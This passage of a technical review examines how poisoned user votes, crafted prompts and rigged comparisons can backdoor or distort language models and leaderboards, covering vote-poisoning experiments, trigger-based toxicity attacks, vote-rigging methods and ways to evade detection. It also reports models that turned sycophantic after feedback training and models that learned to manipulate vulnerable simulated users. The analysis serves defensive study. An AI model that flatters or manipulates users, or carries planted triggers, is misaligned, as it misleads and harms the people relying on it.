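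The attacker writes prompts that mention both an ordinary answer and a false one and make the model about equally likely to give either. The attacker then votes for the false answer or against the ordinary one, depending on which the model gives. The developer later trains the model on these votes along with everyone else's.

### Why the answer must appear sometimes, but not always

Hillel and colleagues set three conditions for a useful prompt. It should resemble the question other users will ask, so that the effect carries over to them. The false answer must be likely enough for the attacker to receive and approve it, but not certain, because training cannot make a certain answer more likely.

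A model with only two possible answers shows why votes work best between the extremes. Let p be the probability of the false answer, and measure the model's leaning by the log-odds of p. An upvote for the false answer raises the log-odds with a force proportional to 1 − p, and a downvote for the ordinary answer raises them with a force proportional to p. The attacker can cast the upvote in a share p of conversations and the downvote in the rest, so the average push per conversation is

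p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is 0.5 when p is 50%, but only 0.02 when p is 1% or 99%, and two millionths when p is one in a million. A user who told a model to repeat a false sentence, and approved when it did, would achieve little because the model was almost sure to obey anyway. An upvote for a rare answer has a force close to 1, but when p is 1%, the attacker would need about 100 conversations to get the chance to cast one.

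Hillel and colleagues also describe their prompts as ones where the log-probability ratio between the policy and the reference model starts near zero. This doesn't distinguish them from other prompts, because the two models are identical before training and the ratio is zero for every response to every prompt. The relevant difference is how likely the model is to give the false answer before training.

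KTO, the method used in these experiments to train on single votes, gives an upvote less effect once the policy has made the approved answer far more likely than the reference model would. This gives no protection here because an answer that starts at 50% can at most double in probability, so its log ratio is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, this changes the input to the loss function's sigmoid by at most 0.07. If the reference point stays near zero, the curve is still close to its steepest there, so KTO barely reduces the upvote's effect.

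The condition is also easy to meet. Hillel and colleagues report on their workshop poster that Zephyr-7B gave the false answer to the prompts 68% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and GPT-5 43%. These figures include replies that mixed the false content with correct information. By the formula above, even a rate of 68% leaves the push at 87% of its maximum. The researchers only tested GPT-5's responses to the prompts and did not train it, so its result doesn't show whether votes would change a model of that size.

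### What the votes changed

For the main tests, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general chat preferences. They cross-checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. A script assembled the training set from stored facts and answers and assigned the votes by rule, with no real users voting. The simulated attacker therefore never gave up or voted by mistake.

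The attack's targets were invented animals, false financial news and code that skips a standard security check when it connects to a website.

| Target | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Choice between two answers | The false claim rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained the question itself |
| Invented animals | Open-ended question | The claim mostly failed to appear; it reached 16% with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 |
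| False financial news | Choice between two answers | The false story rose from 34% to 80.7% |
| Insecure code | Coding request | The flaw appeared in 60% of cases |

The second row is closest to what another user would experience, and it shows a weak effect. Even when half of all the votes came from the attacker, about five in six answers to a plain question showed no sign of the invented animal. The poster gives a lower figure of 11% for invented facts at a large volume of data, and 8% for false news. It also gives 86.7% for the multiple-choice news test, against 80.7% in the paper. Varying the wording of the attacker's prompts raised open-ended success by only about 2.5 points, so repeating one template does not explain the low success rate.

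Some of the 16% may not come from the attack. GPT-4o judged the open-ended answers and was told to count any claim that treated a fictional entity as real, so a clean model that made up an answer about an unfamiliar name could also count as poisoned. Hillel and colleagues checked the judge against human reviewers, who agreed with every verdict they looked at. However, the team had already used earlier disagreements to improve the judge's instructions, so the perfect agreement is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy.

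In a separate test of the same training method, Hillel and colleagues put the false answers directly in the training data, next to the plain question and with an approving vote. With the same 200 poisoned examples, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. An attacker who could write 200 training examples thus did far better than one who could cast 5,000 votes. Part of this advantage arose because the test asked almost the same question as the training examples. But a user cannot arrange that match, because the model will hardly ever give the desired answer to a plain question about an invented animal, which leaves the user with nothing to approve.

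Code was the exception, and the same reasoning may explain why. The insecure setting is a short addition to a program, and programmers do write it, so it probably appears often in a model's training data. The attacker only had to make an existing behavior more common. Hillel and colleagues tested just one coding flaw, so the 60% might not hold for a vulnerability that takes several unusual lines.

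### What a choice between two answers measures

The large effects in the table are mostly from multiple-choice tests, in which the model picks between a false answer and an ordinary one. Random guessing would pick the false answer half the time, so the rise from 5% to 51% means that the model went from rarely choosing it to choosing it about as often as chance. Only the 65% result shows a preference for the false answer, and that preference is modest.

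A model can be indifferent between two answers in a forced choice and still almost never make the false claim unprompted. The rise from 5% to 65% multiplies the odds of the false claim by about 35. If a clean model made that claim in one open-ended answer in 10,000 and the votes multiplied those odds by the same factor, the claim would still appear in only about one answer in 280. The odds for false news rose less than those for the invented animals, by a factor of about eight. The final figure for false news is higher mainly because the clean model already picked the false story a third of the time.

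The test also resembles the attack. The attacker's prompts show the model a false answer and an ordinary one, and the attacker's votes reward it for giving the false one. A multiple-choice question presents much the same choice, so a model that had learned only to favour the false option when it sees both would do well on the test and badly on a plain question, which is the pattern in the results. Hillel and colleagues also used one file of invented statements for both training and testing, and the example question they print draws on it. Part of the score may therefore come from the model recognising a sentence that the votes had already rewarded.

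The two kinds of test also used different training settings. For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers made one pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.0001. For the open-ended tests, they made three passes at a fifth of that rate to keep the model from collapsing. The 65% and 16% figures therefore come from differently trained models, not from a single model that prefers a claim but rarely makes it. The lower learning rate may have weakened the effect in the open-ended tests, though the higher rate may have produced models that wrote poor free text.

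Their check on general ability would not have detected this. After the test with direct access to the training data, the model scored 62.9% on TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge exam, compared with 63.2% before. TinyMMLU is also multiple choice, so a model could keep its score while its written answers got worse.

Results from another kind of training also suggest that a model's answers in one question format are a poor guide to its answers in another. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes models that were given more basic text training on false statements, rather than trained on votes. In one example, the poisoned model gave the false answer to a direct question and to a true-or-false question, but often broke the required format when asked to reply yes or no. The models also learned some false claims much better than others after identical exposure. This variation is a reason for caution about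 *LLM Hypnosis*, which reports testing two factual prompts, four headlines and one coding flaw.

### One hundred votes among ten thousand

A 10% poisoning rate is far more than one user could supply to a large service, though Hillel and colleagues call rates of 10% to 40% moderate. A more realistic test mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, a rate of about 1%. Even at that rate, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack.

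The training procedure makes this result less surprising. Training made one pass through the data, and each update used 33 examples regardless of the dataset's size. Each poisoned vote therefore had a thirty-third of the influence on one update, whether the dataset contained 2,000 examples or 10,000. More clean data meant more updates, but it did not reduce the weight of any poisoned vote, much as in the version of the marzipan example with plain gradient steps.

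The clean examples also contained little that would correct what the model had learned from the attack. They were general chat data, and few of them can have concerned an emergency rise in interest rates or the other invented headlines. In a real service, people would also ask about interest rates and vote for accurate answers, which would directly counteract the attacker's votes. The test shows that unrelated feedback dilutes the attack only slightly, but it does not measure how well the attack would survive honest feedback on the same subject.

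In their poster, Hillel and colleagues go further and propose that clean preference data helps the poisoned behaviour generalise. Clarke and colleagues found such an effect only when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and UltraFeedback's general chat data probably does not. The more cautious reading is that the clean votes did little to weaken the attack.

### Other training methods and the missing reward model

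Hillel and colleagues state in their abstract that the effects persist under DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, but the effects were much smaller than under KTO and none exceeded 11%. The loss functions don't explain the difference, since at the start of training and with equal β, one DPO pair pushes the false answer up and the ordinary one down twice as hard as a KTO upvote and downvote together. The training settings may be the cause. The researchers matched them to the KTO runs as closely as they could, but settings that suit one method may not suit the other. A service that collects only thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes would also have to construct pairs before it could use DPO, since a vote on one answer doesn't show whether it is better or worse than another.

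Neither method trains a separate reward model. The paper's subtitle refers to the fragility of RLHF, but its experiments don't show how the same votes would affect a reward model such as P[Love], Meta's model for user reactions. Such a model could learn to overrate the false answer, but, as with "marzipan", the inflated score would affect the policy only if the policy wrote that answer during reinforcement learning. If the developer reused the attacker's prompts at that stage, the policy would write the false answer about half the time in reply to them, but hardly ever in reply to a plain question.

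This suggests that a separate reward model would make invented facts harder to spread. However, in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, reinforcement learning blocked small attacks but helped larger ones generalise to new topics. The same could happen with votes, so the KTO results alone are not enough to predict the outcome.

### Which targets suit a voter

A voter can most easily influence choices that a model already makes in more than one way. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a travel assistant that learns from user ratings which flight providers people prefer. An assistant that recommends several airlines already gives the wanted answer sometimes but not always, as the attack requires. A dishonest user could ask ordinary questions and vote for one airline whenever it came up. The training prompts would then resemble other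 customers' questions, so the step that mostly failed for invented animals would largely disappear. This attack doesn't require anyone to believe anything false, and it may be a more practical use of votes than planting facts.

Popular subjects are harder to poison because honest users vote on them too. If thousands of people rate the same airline honestly, a few hundred dishonest votes will move its score only a little, just as 200 poisoned comparisons barely moved the score of a common word. An invented animal gets no honest votes, but hardly anyone asks about it. The most exposed subjects are probably those in between, such as a small company or a little-known software package, where a false answer could mislead someone but few honest users leave feedback. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a case.

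The attacker also cannot control how the developer uses the votes. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial providers disclose little about their procedures and may already filter out this kind of feedback. They contacted major providers before publishing.

### Prompts without votes

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, gave the attacker even less control. Their malicious users supplied only prompts, not votes, and the reward model did not change. The attack is therefore on the policy's training rather than reward model poisoning in the strict sense.

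The attack exploits mistakes that the reward model already makes. Some prompts lead a language model to write toxic text that the reward model wrongly scores as acceptable. If a developer uses those prompts for reinforcement learning, training makes the toxic replies more likely because they earned a good score. When all of the prompts contain the same trigger, such as a politician's name, the language model may learn to write toxic text whenever the trigger appears.

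Chen and colleagues looked for such prompts by selecting existing sentences and by generating new text with an automatic search. They used GPT-2 as a stand-in for the target model, so the attacker did not need access to the target's internals or its reward model. The reward models were ready-made classifiers for hate speech, toxic comments or sentiment, which are simpler than the preference-trained scorers in earlier sections and probably easier to fool.

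In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used PPO to train the chat version of Llama-2 7B. The training set had 4,000 prompts, so a 1% poisoning rate meant poisoning 40 of them. They then gave the model 700 toxic comments to respond to, with and without the trigger. Another classifier scored the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 1, and they averaged the scores.

| Poisoning rate | Selected prompts: without trigger | Selected prompts: with trigger | Generated prompts: without trigger | Generated prompts: with trigger |
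|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.139 | 0.217 |

Before this training, the model's replies had a toxicity score of 0.079 without the trigger and 0.074 with it. At a 1% poisoning rate, the generated prompts more than tripled the toxicity of replies to the trigger, while replies without it stayed at the original level. The selected prompts had a much smaller effect, with scores of 0.138 with the trigger and 0.109 without it.

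Poisoning 1% of the data, or 40 prompts, produced the highest score in the table, 0.254, while poisoning 5% produced a score of 0.179. Chen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning seems to hold up well at high poisoning rates, but that would not explain why the score rises again at 20%. The scores without the trigger also vary, from 0.078 to 0.156, with no clear pattern. This looks like normal variation between single training runs, and if so, the true effect of 40 prompts could be well below 0.254. The comparison model had no further training, so some of the change may come from PPO itself.

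Their experiments with smaller models had better controls. They used three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3, and compared the crafted prompts with clean training data and with randomly chosen sentences containing the trigger. The table shows how toxic the models' replies to prompts with the trigger were after training on everyday dialogue.

| Model size | Before training | Clean prompts | Random sentences with trigger | Selected prompts | Generated prompts |
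|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 0.260 | 0.056 | 0.130 | 0.201 | 0.252 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.154 | 0.164 | 0.256 | 0.235 | 0.199 |
| 125 million | 0.144 | 0.222 | 0.169 | 0.173 | 0.243 |

The attack worked as intended in the largest model, where clean training cut toxicity from 0.260 to 0.056 and the generated prompts prevented nearly all of that improvement for the trigger. In the middle model, random sentences raised toxicity more than either kind of crafted prompt. In the smallest, the generated prompts raised toxicity only 0.021 above the clean result, and the selected ones made replies less toxic. The generated prompts did better with training prompts from Reddit comments, where they raised toxicity above the clean result at all three sizes. The attack therefore seems to work, but not reliably, and a user could not count on the result that Chen and colleagues obtained with Llama-2.

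By one estimate, two to ten malicious users could supply 1% of the prompts. This is based on a training set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts, of which 1% is 40 to 200, and on the average of about 38 prompts per user in OpenAI's InstructGPT project. OpenAI accepted up to 200 prompts from each user, so a single user could in principle have supplied the full 1%. The estimate is of little use for judging a service with millions of users, where 1% of the prompts would be a very large number.

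Chen and colleagues expect stronger language models to be harder targets because they refuse many of the prompts, leaving no toxic text for the reward model to score wrongly. The attack also depends on the reward model continuing to make the same mistake, which an attacker who controls only the prompts cannot ensure. If the developer switches to a reward model that detects the toxic replies, reinforcement learning on the attacker's prompts will train the policy to avoid them.

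## Public feedback in deployed systems

Companies rarely explain how they use votes in training. OpenAI has published accounts of two problems with its reward signals: a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a habit of mentioning goblins that the company traced to its source in 2026. OpenAI reported no attacker in either case, so neither is confirmed as deliberate reward model poisoning. Both involved models that millions of people used, whereas the poisoning experiments described so far used small models in laboratories.

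### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes a model on good sample answers, then runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. By the time it published this account, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

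The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept this behaviour in check. It thinks the votes probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and reports no test with only the votes removed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the votes contributed.

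An invented example shows how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the vote-based reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the votes get a share a of the total weight, the candid answer leads by

(1 − a) × 1 − a × 2 = 1 − 3a.

If the developer gives the votes a weight a of 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. If the votes stay the same and only the weight rises to 40%, the candid answer trails by 0.2 points. With β at 0.2, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the candid answer by about 7 in the first case and the odds of the flattering answer by about 2.7 in the second.

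OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the reward was based on the same votes, so the trial was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to win approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

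The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

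The votes in this incident may all have been sincere. Meta's P[Love], the reward model trained on "love" reactions, similarly learned to overrate warm farewells. Votes affect training regardless of the voters' motives, so honest users can distort a reward if enough of them share a bias.

A small group of dishonest users would find it much harder to make ChatGPT more agreeable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and votes on almost any topic can affect how much the reward favours agreement. But OpenAI did not disclose how many votes it used, how it weighted them or whether it filtered them, so the incident can't be used to estimate how many dishonest votes an attack would need.

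### A word rewarded by accident

The goblin case is closer to the marzipan example, because a reward signal favoured particular words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit back to at least November 2025. After GPT-5.1 launched that month, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

Conversations in which users had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response in these conversations as in others. The system prompt for this personality called for playful language, and OpenAI had trained the model with a reward that encouraged this style.

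OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin" and checking how each reward signal scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI does not link this reward to user votes, so the case is evidence of how a distorted reward affects a model, but not of how crowdsourced feedback distorts a reward.

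Reinforcement learning could hardly reward "marzipan" because the policy almost never wrote it. The Nerdy prompt probably removed that obstacle for "goblin" and "gremlin" by encouraging whimsical metaphors. The use of these words then spread to other prompts, a possibility that the marzipan example left open. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The absolute rise must have been smaller without the prompt, because the words were much rarer there to begin with.

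The habit also outlasted the reward. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5. A search of that model's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. According to OpenAI, models learned the habit from the reward, and their answers then became training data that strengthened it. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress them. The effects of a deliberately poisoned reward could persist in the same way, and a developer would have to clean the later training data as well as fix the reward.

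### Feedback that rewards manipulation or harm

The GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour towards users in general, but training on feedback can also make a model treat a few users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

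The vulnerable users' own words acted as a trigger, although nobody had planted one. A developer who checked average behaviour could easily miss the problem, just as tests on ordinary prompts failed to reveal the secret word in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. Further safety training and automatic filtering of bad answers helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler. The users were simulated, so the experiment cannot show how often real feedback would have this effect.

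Real conversations contain praise for answers that a developer would not want to reward. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of chat logs. One came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, and the other from WildChat, a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. The study looked for feedback in users' next messages, such as "Great job!" or a correction, and did not use button votes.

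The researchers sampled three sets of 1,000 prompts from each collection: prompts that had led to praise, prompts that had led to criticism, and prompts chosen at random. They scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests. In the Arena logs, many of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise as encouragement.

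The difference was small, but the measurement may understate it. GPT-4o-mini classified the feedback as praise, criticism or neither, and matched the human labels only 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations. Random classification errors would make the groups look more alike than they were. The study does not establish what share of all praise went to harmful answers.

The users who praised the model to get harmful answers were trying to influence the current conversation, not a future model. If a developer collected that praise as positive feedback, it would still reward harmful compliance, as Rando and Tramèr's flipped labels did. The main difference is that the praise includes no secret trigger, so any effect would appear on ordinary harmful requests, where a developer is more likely to test for it.

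Liu and colleagues also trained two models on the praise and criticism with KTO, the method for single votes. Vicuna-7B did no better on an easy benchmark when trained on the Arena feedback, and its score on a harder one fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral-7B started from much lower scores and improved in every case, though the Arena feedback barely raised its score on the harder benchmark. Both benchmarks measured the quality of answers to ordinary requests, so it remains untested whether the praise made the models more likely to do harm.

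### Rigging the votes on a comparison site

Public comparison sites let researchers estimate how many dishonest votes it takes to change a real ranking. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a single score for each model. A reward model uses the same formula but computes its scores from the text.

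To rig a leaderboard that hides model names, an attacker first has to identify the models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple classifier based on word counts could recognise a chosen model's answers with about 95% accuracy. The researchers then used the leaderboard's record of 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to simulate an attacker who voted only when the classifier detected the chosen model.

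| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Rigged votes needed | Rigged votes as a share of existing votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 3.5% | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 77,509 | 903 | 1.2% | 60,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 0.7% | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 6.6% | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 2,443 | 126 | 5.2% | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 15.6% | 24,000 |

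The researchers conclude that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Most of their results fit this, but pushing the third-ranked model down one place took 3,125 votes. The attacker also needs far more conversations than votes, because with 129 models, a given model appears in only about one in 65 comparisons.

The attacks in the table make up between 0.7% and 15.6% of the votes on the target model. Their share of all votes is much smaller (696 votes are 0.04% of 1.7 million), but most of those votes compare other models and affect the target's score only indirectly. The distinction between these two shares also mattered for "marzipan".

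In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) made the attack more efficient by also rigging votes in comparisons that didn't include the target. If the target ranks just below model B, a vote for any other model over B lowers B's score and can let the target overtake it. In an idealised test where the attacker always knew which models were answering, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker used only comparisons that included the target. Even when the target never appeared in a comparison, the attack raised it by five or six places.

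Adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the gain in rank by no more than about one place. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess which models were answering, the average gain was three to five places.

However, ranks can exaggerate the distortion because neighbouring models often have almost equal scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing as little as 0.003% of the votes, with no dishonest votes added, can change the order of the top models. A similarly small change in a reward model's scores might have little effect on its behaviour.

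In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a smaller public record of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 rigged votes, or 2% of the total. With up to 10,000 rigged votes, some could gain as many as 20 places.

They also tested an attack that needs no false votes. The attacker writes prompts in a language that the target model handles unusually well and then votes honestly, so checking the votes for accuracy would not reveal the attack. The attack works because the site's overall ranking gives each model one score for all languages. A reward model takes the prompt as input and could learn that the target's answers are better only in that language, so the same attack should distort it less.

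### Safeguards on the comparison site

When researchers reported these weaknesses to Chatbot Arena in 2024, it already had bot detection and usage limits. It later moved to add logins and further checks. The simulations left out these protections and tested other defences on the votes themselves.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested a defence that compares each user's votes with the usual pattern. The defence caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores made these attackers detectable, but also made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

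Min and colleagues found a similar weakness. When their attacker cast ordinary votes about 20% of the time, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past win rates. Under the strictest version of this filter, the attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest. Like the high-loss filter that failed against RankPoison, this filter keeps false votes in close contests.

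In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. Some attempts may have gone unnoticed, however, since the simulations suggest that a careful attacker could be hard to detect.

### From public votes to training data

Votes cast to rig a leaderboard can poison a reward model only if a developer trains the model on them. LMSYS (2023), the group that launched Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations with votes and stressed that such data was expensive to collect, citing an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. LMArena (2025) later released 140,000 more. Each record contains both models' answers and the user's verdict, so a developer can turn any record with a clear winner into a preference pair.

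The site has also shared data directly with the companies whose models it ranks. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* offered companies that wanted to improve their models early access to conversations that included their own models' answers. The version updated in April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, commits the site to sharing conversation data from tests of unreleased models for the same purpose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of 2 million comparisons, concludes that a few companies received a disproportionate share of the data and private testing opportunities. The policies do not specify how companies train on the data. Companies could use the conversations for supervised fine-tuning and ignore the votes, or train a reward model on both.

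If a company trained a reward model on rigged votes, the effect would depend on how the attacker had voted. An attacker who always favoured one model would be rewarding its style. This would work even if the records did not name the models, because a reward model could use the same differences in wording that let a simple classifier recognise a model. The more efficient attack would probably have a less focused effect. Many of its votes favour whichever answer comes from the weaker model, so they would reward many different styles and teach the reward model to value quality slightly less.

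If 2,000 rigged votes ended up in a release of 140,000, they would make up 1.4% of it, a share comparable to that in some laboratory experiments. Shen and colleagues needed to poison only 1% of their data, but they could edit the winning answers, while a voter on a comparison site can only judge what the two models write. Nobody has measured how strongly a reward model would learn a rival model's style from so few votes.

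A developer who downloads the data would also have trouble finding the rigged votes. The main fields that LMArena lists for its 2025 release identify each session but not the person voting. About 70% of the votes were the first in their session, so an attacker who started a new session for each vote would not stand out. The site's operators may be able to link these votes through accounts or network addresses, but anyone training on the public release has to rely on the operators' checks.

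## How much poisoned feedback is needed

The attacks described so far use anywhere from 40 crafted prompts to about 16,500 flipped labels. The table below compares the main ones, with one or two representative settings each. It also includes *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which ran the same attacks on 21 models. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Study | Models | What the attacker controlled | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Measure | Effect on the reward model | Effect on the policy |
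|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2, LLaMA-7B | Responses and labels | Varies by dataset | 1% | Rejected answers that rank first with a fixed string added | 85.5–89.7% | No policy trained |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA-7B | Any label | Up to 16,500 | 5% | Length | Longer response wins 41.5% → 50.2% | Answers 36% longer |
| Rando and Tramèr, 2023 | Llama-2 7B | Prompts and labels | 212; 2,130 | 0.5%; 5% | Accuracy and harmful answers with trigger | Accuracy 73.3% → 42.5%; 28.2% | Still refusing at 4%, clearly more harmful at 5% |
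| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA-7B | Any label | About 90 | 0.3% | Success of one promoted answer | Matches or beats 100% of alternatives | Target picked 93% of the time at 1% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024 | FLAN-T5 XL and XXL | Whole pairs | 2,000; 3,500 | 4.6%; 1.0% | Praise for a chosen name | Praise wins 30.5% → 95.2%; 62.1% → 91.2% | In 10% → 100%; 19% → 71% of top-ranked answers |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2 7B chat | Prompts only | 40 | 1% | Toxicity from 0 to 1 | Unchanged | 0.074 → 0.254 |
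| Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2 7B | Prompts, and labels selected with a clean copy of the model | 212 | 0.5% | Harmfulness from 1 to 5 | No reward model | 3.42 |
| Fu and colleagues, 2024 | 21 models, 0.5B to 14B | Prompts and labels | 3,098 | 5% | Fall in helpfulness with trigger | No reward model | 21 to 58 points |
| Hillel and colleagues, 2025 | Zephyr-7B | Prompts and votes | 200 | 10% | False news picked over an ordinary answer | No reward model | 34% → 80.7% |
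| Tong and colleagues, 2025 | Mistral-7B as judge | Answers, grades and choice of examples | – | 10% | Top grades for answers with a rare token | 0% → 94% (judge) | No policy trained |
| Kusaka and colleagues, 2025 | Phi-3.5-mini | Any label | About 5,600 | 3.5% | Length | No reward model | Answers 27% longer |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3 8B, Qwen3 | Prompts and labels | – | 5% | Harmful answers with trigger | – | Almost none |
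| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 2026 | Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Whole pairs | – | 10% | Negative remarks about AI | No reward model | 1% → 30%; 1% → 7% |

### Why the table gives no threshold

Attacks with the same poisoning rate can have very different effects. Rando and Tramèr poisoned 5% of the preference data, as did Sanderson and colleagues, but only Rando and Tramèr's attack, which also poisoned the supervised data, changed the policy much.

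The attacks that needed the fewest poisoned labels also assumed unusually powerful attackers. In Wu and colleagues' study, the attacker could pick any 90 of 30,000 labels to poison, and in Pathmanathan and colleagues' study, the attacker had a clean copy of the target model. An ordinary worker, who sees only the pairs assigned to them, would probably need to poison more labels.

The researchers chose most of the rates in advance, and few are measured minimums. Rando and Tramèr did not test fewer than 212 conversations, so the smallest number that would harm their reward model is unknown.

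### The same attacks on 21 models

PoisonBench removes some of these differences by keeping the method fixed and varying the model. Fu and colleagues left the supervised data clean and poisoned only the preference pairs used for DPO. They tested open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Like the models in most rows of the table, these are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

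The first task, content injection, is to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset by adding a short everyday question to the prompt as a trigger and having GPT-4o-mini work the target term into the preferred response. The score is the increase, compared with a model trained on clean data, in the share of answers that contain the term when the trigger is present.

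In the second task, alignment deterioration, the attacker tries to make one quality of the model's answers worse. The task uses UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores every response separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The attacker takes pairs that differ on one of these, adds the trigger and labels the worse response as preferred. Fu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data, favouring pairs of similar overall quality because flipped labels are harder to notice there. A public reward model then scored the finished models' answers.

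In content injection, the same poison at the same rate affected models very differently. Averaged over the four names, the share of triggered answers that mentioned the injected name rose by 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Results also varied widely between names for a single model. With Llama-2 7B, the share rose by 96 points for Trump but only 4 points for Tesla. Fu and colleagues suspect that names a clean model already uses are easier to inject, though they don't think this explains everything.

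The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. Llama-3 8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 97 points with the out-of-place word that Rando and Tramèr had used, but by only 7 with "please" and 6 with the everyday question. This fits the marzipan example, since honest pairs contain "please" often enough to teach the model to ignore it.

The attack usually stayed hidden when the trigger was absent. For most models, the rate of mentioning the name then differed from the clean model's by less than 2 points, though for Llama-2 13B it differed by 16 points for Starbucks. Triggered answers could also become less helpful. When judging helpfulness, GPT-4o-mini preferred the clean Qwen-1.5-14B's answers to the dataset's own 58% of the time, but this fell to 26% after the Trump attack, so users might notice a strong attack on this model.

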